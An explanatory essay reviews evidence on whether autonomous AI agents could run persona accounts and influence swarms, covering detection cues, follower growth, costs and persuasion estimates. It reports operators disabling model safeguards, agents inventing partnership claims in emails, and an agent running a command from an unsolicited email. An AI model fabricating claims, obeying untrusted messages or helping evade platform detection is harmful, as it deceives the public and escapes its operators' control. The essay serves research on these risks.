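Almost every known synthetic persona account has had a person behind it, choosing the posts or at least designing the software that wrote them. That work limits how many personas one operator can run and how long the operator can wait for followers. An autonomous agent could take over that work. The fullest argument that this would be dangerous is in *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (Schroeder, Cha and colleagues, 2025), a paper by 22 researchers in fields from computer science to psychology.

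### How a swarm would work

Schroeder, Cha and colleagues define an AI swarm as a set of AI-controlled agents that have lasting identities and memories, coordinate towards a shared aim while varying what they say, and adapt to how people and platforms respond. The agents need very little human supervision and can work on several platforms.

Suppose someone uses AI agents to make voters distrust the election authorities. The agents would map who follows whom and look for receptive communities, such as anglers or nurses. They would join each community as personas with the right slang and interests, post there for months, and keep testing which wordings win followers. When one agent found something that worked, the others would quickly adopt it. The angler and nurse personas would start to voice the same doubt about the vote count only after they had become popular.

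Schroeder, Cha and colleagues argue that people adjust their opinions more to what their peers seem to think than to evidence. A follower might ignore one persona's remark but take it seriously when several seemingly unrelated people agree, so no single persona would have to be very persuasive. Autonomous agents could also avoid mistakes that exposed earlier networks. Reporters linked the pro-Trump personas on TikTok partly because their captions had the same missing space, and agents that wrote each caption afresh would not leave that clue.

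Staff at the Internet Research Agency, a Russian organisation, ran fake Twitter accounts during the 2016 US election. One per cent of users saw 70% of its content, and researchers found no detectable effect on opinions or turnout. Schroeder, Cha and colleagues think AI could run such campaigns more cheaply and quickly than people can.

They say the harms depend on how people respond, since people may also move to smaller communities or rely more on verified news outlets. If AI posts flood the feeds, they expect users and ranking algorithms to fall back on signs of status such as follower counts and verification badges. That would make an established persona account worth more to a buyer.

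### Where the known cases stand

*Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* (Schroeder, Lutscher and colleagues, October 2026), a paper about the risks for African countries, gives five conditions researchers can use to test whether a system is a swarm. The system must have several agents, and those agents must coordinate, keep an identity or role over time, adapt, and share out tasks and revise tactics among themselves. A system can meet each condition to a greater or lesser degree. High volume alone doesn't make a system a swarm, and neither does using fake accounts to repost centrally written messages on a fixed schedule.

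The closest thing to a documented swarm appears in a New York Times report of 18 September 2026, which JamesWNeal (2026) quotes on Mastodon. US officials said that agents running on Chinese models had handled every stage of influence campaigns, from creating the fake accounts to coordinating their posts. In most cases the operators had turned off the models' safeguards against such use.

The paper on Africa nevertheless concludes that there is no clear evidence of fully autonomous swarms running influence operations at scale. The two statements are compatible, because people still started the campaigns and disabled the safeguards. In the quoted description, the officials also don't say whether the agents adapted to readers' reactions or how many people followed the accounts.

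Schroeder, Lutscher and colleagues divide AI-enabled influence into four levels. The level given for each case below is inferred from what investigators have published about it. Some of the accounts were commercial.

| Level | What the AI does | Known cases |
|---|---|---|
| 1. AI-assisted content | Writes, translates or varies posts for a human operator | Jessica Foster, Emily Hart, American Patriot, probably most accounts that AI Forensics monitored |
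| 2. Coordinated synthetic personas | Gives several accounts different identities and a common line, mostly under human direction | The pro-Trump personas on TikTok, if a few operators ran them |
| 3. Adaptive multi-agent campaign | Responds to engagement and changes messages or targets with less supervision | Possibly the campaigns the US officials described |
| 4. Goal-revising swarm | Also changes intermediate objectives and keeps the campaign going | None |

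American Patriot posted unattended for a night, but it belongs on the lowest level because the operator had scripted that activity. The levels mostly describe groups of accounts, so it isn't obvious where a lone agent would fit. An agent that built one persona to a million followers by itself would have done the hardest part of a swarm's work without being a swarm.

Schroeder, Lutscher and colleagues expect operations that mix people and AI to come before autonomous ones. People would supply accounts, local knowledge and credible identities, while AI would supply volume, translation and variations. One state-backed campaign produced more articles when it adopted AI, and a survey experiment detected no loss of credibility.

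### Getting an account

Agents that operate openly have often needed help to get or keep accounts. AI Digest, a research and education project, runs the AI Village, in which agents from several companies each get a computer, internet access and an open-ended goal. In 2025, OpenAI's o1 began collecting upvotes on its Reddit comments so that it could later post on the site's forums, but Reddit suspended it for being a bot, according to AI Digest's *Season 1 Recap*. AI Digest also reports that Google's Gemini accidentally published its Twitter password while asking for technical support, and that Twitter suspended it. In 2026, a human had to verify Gemini's account on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, according to AI Digest's *#rest Collaboration Showcase*.

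None of these agents had an operator who was willing to cheat. Someone running hidden personas can buy a phone verification code for about ten cents, and researchers for NATO StratCom COE found ready-made fake advertising accounts for Meta, TikTok and YouTube on sale and bought some. The officials' statement is the only direct evidence that agents have themselves created accounts for an influence campaign. Whether they do hardly matters in practice, since a person can open an account in minutes and give the agent the password.

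### Gaining followers without a person choosing the posts

Several people have tested whether autonomous agents can build an audience, and the agents did badly. In late January 2026 a programmer told an agent to build an audience online and let it decide what to make and publish. feralghost (2026), in *I Ran an AI Agent 24/7 for 55 Days*, reports that it published 104 YouTube videos, which got 8,600 views and four subscribers. The experiment cost $115 a month, or about $210 in total, which is $53 per subscriber. Sellers on the account market Fameswap asked an average of $51 per thousand subscribers.

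The agent gained one subscriber for every 2,150 views, not much worse than the one follower per 1,300 to 2,000 views that Emily Hart's operator reported. Four subscribers are too few to make the ratio reliable, but the comparison suggests that the agent's main problem was getting views, which averaged 83 per video.

According to AI Digest (2025), the AI Village's staff told their agents in November 2025 to start blogs and "establish an audience", then left them almost entirely alone. The most popular blog, by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, gained 98 subscribers in a week and had 106 by the time of Tekofsky's review of the year, *What did we learn from the AI Village in 2025?* She notes that the agents' audience often consisted of people already watching the project.

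*More capable AI, less money raised* (Tekofsky, 2026) compares two charity fundraisers promoted by AI agents, and the better models did not attract more people. Claude Sonnet 3.7 gained hundreds of Twitter followers while promoting the 2025 fundraiser, but the newer GPT-5.4 gained barely ten in 2026. In 2025 people could chat with the agents and help them. In 2026 the chat was closed to humans, and an AI fundraiser was no longer a novelty. The 2026 agents also promoted their fundraiser mostly to other AIs. On one small blogging site for agents, Claude Opus wrote 187,270 of the 187,460 comments.

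These agents were openly AI. A persona presented as human would lose that novelty but might gain from followers' belief that she is real, so the results may not apply to such personas.

Truth Terminal, an openly AI-run account on X, did become popular. Andy Ayrey, an artist and web designer in New Zealand, launched it in spring 2024 to post crude jokes and philosophical musings. It had only a few dozen followers until the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen began joking with it that summer and gave it $50,000 in bitcoin, according to Helm in The Information. In October, Ettinger of the Daily Dot reported that it had 63,400 followers.

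Lazar (2024) reports in *The Rise and Fall (and Rise Again) of the First AI Agent Millionaire* that Ayrey filtered out racist posts and chose which posts the account replied to. When an unknown person created a cryptocurrency token based on a joke religion that the account promoted, the account's 1.93 million tokens were briefly worth a million dollars on paper. Lazar stresses that the AI did not do this by itself. The few dozen followers the account had before Andreessen arrived are a better guide to what its posts achieved alone.

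Tabiji, a travel-safety channel without a persona, has the best result for an agent that makes videos. One agent turns an idea about a tourist scam into a short film and publishes it on four platforms. Its operator reports 18.1 million views in 90 days on Zonted, with 98.6% of the reach among people who didn't follow the channel, and calls a reason to follow "the scarcest thing of all". The operator also used Reddit to find out what travellers wanted, built up the accounts' activity so that they would look human, and hired a person to follow and like other accounts by hand. The figures are self-reported, but they suggest that an agent's videos can reach millions when people help with the rest.

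No published case shows an AI agent gaining even a thousand followers without a person choosing its posts or replies, designing its strategy, or attracting followers through their own fame. The published tests all used models that companies have since replaced with more capable ones.

### Staying undetected

Agents can pass as human in private, as one did for a week in the romance-scam study, but nobody appears to have measured how long a hidden agent-run persona lasts on a public platform. Indirect evidence comes from NATO StratCom COE's latest test, in which Instagram and TikTok removed only a small share of the inauthentic accounts, while X and the Russian network VKontakte removed more. Those accounts supplied bought likes and comments, so they didn't have to maintain a persona for months.

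Agents behave in recognisable ways when nobody disguises them. Many run on a timer, so they post at regular intervals. *The Moltbook Illusion* (2026) uses this regularity to separate autonomous accounts on Moltbook from accounts that people were steering. Promotion and spam came mainly from the irregular, human-influenced accounts, while the regular ones spread their posts more evenly over technical, philosophical and social subjects. Only 1.09% of the links between agents were reciprocal, compared with 20% to 30% in human social networks. An operator can vary the posting times and instruct an agent to answer people, so neither regular timing nor low reciprocity would remain a reliable test for long.

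Autonomous agents have had trouble keeping one character for months. In *An Empirical Study of Collective Behaviors and Social Dynamics in Large Language Model Agents*, Hashemi and Macy (2026) studied 32,000 agents on Chirper.ai, a social network without human users. Each agent had a memory, and most had a written backstory. Over time, their posts drifted away from their backstories and became easier to distinguish from human writing. The posts date from April 2023 to May 2024, and later models may stay in character much better.

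More recent agents did develop distinct interests. In the OpenLife project, which ran six agents from March 2026, each agent's independent writing became easier to tell from the others' until mid-May. But when the agents talked to each other on Discord, a chat service, they sounded alike. An operator of many personas would have to prevent that, particularly if the personas often reply to one another.

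Models make more factual and cultural mistakes in many African languages than in English, which makes personas that post in them easier for local people to recognise. But detection software is also weaker in those languages, according to Schroeder, Lutscher and colleagues, and an operator can pay a local speaker to correct the posts.

### Changing minds and taking money

There is no direct evidence on whether an agent-run persona can change its followers' minds. The nearest test, the eight-week experiment, found hardly any effect, but it involved a single chatbot. It is therefore weak evidence about what Schroeder, Cha and colleagues fear most, the effect of many apparent strangers agreeing.

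Agents have earned money openly, but very little. The AI Village's agents raised $1,984 for charity in 2025 and $510 from 17 donors in 2026. In a contest to sell merchandise, the winning agent made a $126 profit.

*OpenLife* (Masumori, Doi and colleagues, 2026) is the most demanding test, because its agents had to earn money to keep running. Each call to a model used up some of an agent's budget, and an agent that ran out would stop. The six agents had memories, tools and public accounts on X, but no assigned task. They ran on models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, including one that ran locally. People repaired faults and opened the accounts, because sign-up forms, phone checks and CAPTCHAs (puzzles that keep software out) are designed for human users.

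The agents started with a fixed balance of $600, and none earned enough to keep running. Their mass posting drew little response, and someone dismissed it as "slop". From 9 May, the researchers gave them an allowance of $15 a day. In mid-June, on about the 85th day, a stranger paid $5, a third of a day's allowance, for a book of essays by an agent called sami. This was the first income any of the agents had earned without being set a task.

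Masumori and colleagues attribute the agents' small earnings to both immature software and the lack of ways for an agent to earn money online. They also observe that models that can solve the problems they are given are much worse at finding the problems they need to solve to keep running. An operator who tells an agent what to sell, and to whom, removes much of that difficulty. The small earnings are therefore better evidence of what agents can earn on their own than of what they could earn with a good business plan.

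In no known case has an agent built a persona by itself and then stolen from its followers. The AI partner in the romance-scam study got only a small favour, and it was following a plan that people had written.

### How many people a large persona could move

If a persona has a million followers, a political message reaches 10% of them, and 1% of those reached change their minds, the message persuades 1,000,000 × 0.10 × 0.01 = 1,000 people.

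None of these shares comes from a measurement of a persona account. The table changes one assumption at a time.

| Assumption | Starting value | Lower value | People moved | Higher value | People moved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Followers | 1 million | 100,000 | 100 | 2.5 million | 2,500 |
| Share reached | 10% | 1% | 100 | 50% | 5,000 |
| Share of those moved | 1% | 0.1% | 100 | 5% | 5,000 |

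The persona would move one person if all three took their lower values and 62,500 if all three took their higher values. The range is this wide because the errors multiply. Fake followers reduce the total further. If half of the million followers were bots, the starting estimate would fall to 500.

The share of followers who would be persuaded is the hardest number to estimate. The 1% used here roughly matches the eight-week experiment's estimated shift of about one percentage point in a hypothetical vote, although that shift is a net change and not a count of people. In the same study, a single open conversation produced a 21-point shift. An agent could argue individually with everyone who wrote to the persona, which Emily Hart's operator had no time to do. If 1,000 followers had such a conversation and 21% changed their minds, that would add about 210 people.

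A thousand followers might decide a close local election if they all lived in the right place, but there would be 20 per state if they were spread evenly over the 50 American states. They are worth much more to an operator who wants money, since 1,000 followers who each spent $10 would bring in $10,000 wherever they lived.

The estimate also leaves out people who don't follow the account. Tabiji's videos reached 6.15 million accounts in 90 days, and influencing one in a thousand of them would be 6,150 people. That rate may be too high, because strangers have no reason to trust a new persona. Still, existing followers may matter less than new viewers to an operator who can make videos that the platform recommends.

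### Scarce attention and cheap waiting

Sceptics argue first that people won't have more time to read the extra posts that agents can produce. Russia's 2016 campaign posted plenty of content, but few users saw much of it, so cheaper content might not have changed the result. At Fameswap's average asking price, a million subscribers would cost about $51,000. Under the starting assumptions above, that is $51 for each person moved, not counting the cost of posts. A campaign might do better with ordinary advertising or a real influencer.

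Money also seems to be the main motive for most persona operators whose aims are known. An operator with a thousand subscribers has more to lose than to gain by lecturing them about politics. The Moltbook accounts fit this pattern, since those with signs of human influence were mostly promoting things.

People who worry about swarms can reply that agents make it easy to wait for an audience to grow. American Patriot's operator spent years on one channel, but an agent could run a thousand personas for as long as necessary, and only a few would have to succeed.

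Whether that pays depends on the cost of running an agent. At feralghost's $115 a month, a thousand personas would cost $1.38 million a year, enough to buy about 27 million subscribers on Fameswap. The personas would need to average 27,000 followers each to match that, and feralghost's agent had four after eight weeks. At $5 a month, they would cost $60,000 a year and would need to average only about 1,200 followers. One persona with 1.2 million followers would be enough, even if the other 999 had none.

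The $5 figure is an assumption, but costs are falling. Schroeder, Lutscher and colleagues cite experiments in which small models on ordinary computers wrote short political messages in the voices of different personas, though nobody has tested such models in a real campaign. However, platforms could delete many of the personas before they succeeded, which would raise the cost of each one that remained.

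The sceptics have a stronger case about agents that work entirely alone than about agents with human help. When an agent fails at one step, a person can usually do that step with little effort. Tabiji's operator hired one person to follow accounts and like posts, and somebody verified Gemini's Moltbook account with a single post. Emily Hart's operator spent up to an hour a day on one persona. An operator who spent an hour a day on only the steps that agents fail at could in principle run many more.

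### Whose aims the agent pursues

In most of the scenarios that cause concern, the agent serves an operator. Even a swarm of agents that revised its intermediate goals would still be working on a campaign that somebody had started. In these cases the operator's aims matter more than the agent's independence, and the likely uses are still selling, fraud and propaganda.

An agent can act for its operator in ways the operator never asked for. When the AI Village's staff told agents to reduce poverty and to promote a game, Claude agents tried to send about 300 emails, most containing invented claims about partnerships with charities or the game's success. Only a few dozen arrived, because most of the addresses didn't exist. Tekofsky reports that the staff then searched 109,000 summaries of the agents' reasoning and found 64 cases where an agent stated that it would make something up and then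 did. An agent running a persona account might likewise promise followers things its operator never approved.

OpenLife's agents come closest to having aims of their own, but people shaped those aims too. Their software came with an instruction not to pursue independent goals, self-preservation or power. The researchers removed this instruction in late April and told the agents they were artificial life. The number of messages the agents sent on their own initiative then rose steeply. Masumori and colleagues made other changes in the same weeks, so they can't say how much of the rise came from the new wording.

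The evidence includes no case of an agent trying to seize resources or escape human control. People controlled the money and could stop any agent, so this is weak evidence about what an unsupervised one would do. An agent that had to pay its own running costs might well sell subscriptions or supplements, and to its followers it would look like any other commercial account.

OpenLife also revealed a risk from outsiders. One agent, liv, received an unsolicited email containing an access key and used the key to run a command before checking who had sent the email. Another, sami, built a small game largely because a stranger on a forum had asked for one. People also tried to persuade Truth Terminal to send them its money, but only Ayrey could make the transfers. An agent that held the password to a popular persona account would have no such safeguard. A stranger who found the right message could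 repurpose the account without buying it or changing its name or login records. Nobody has reported such a case.
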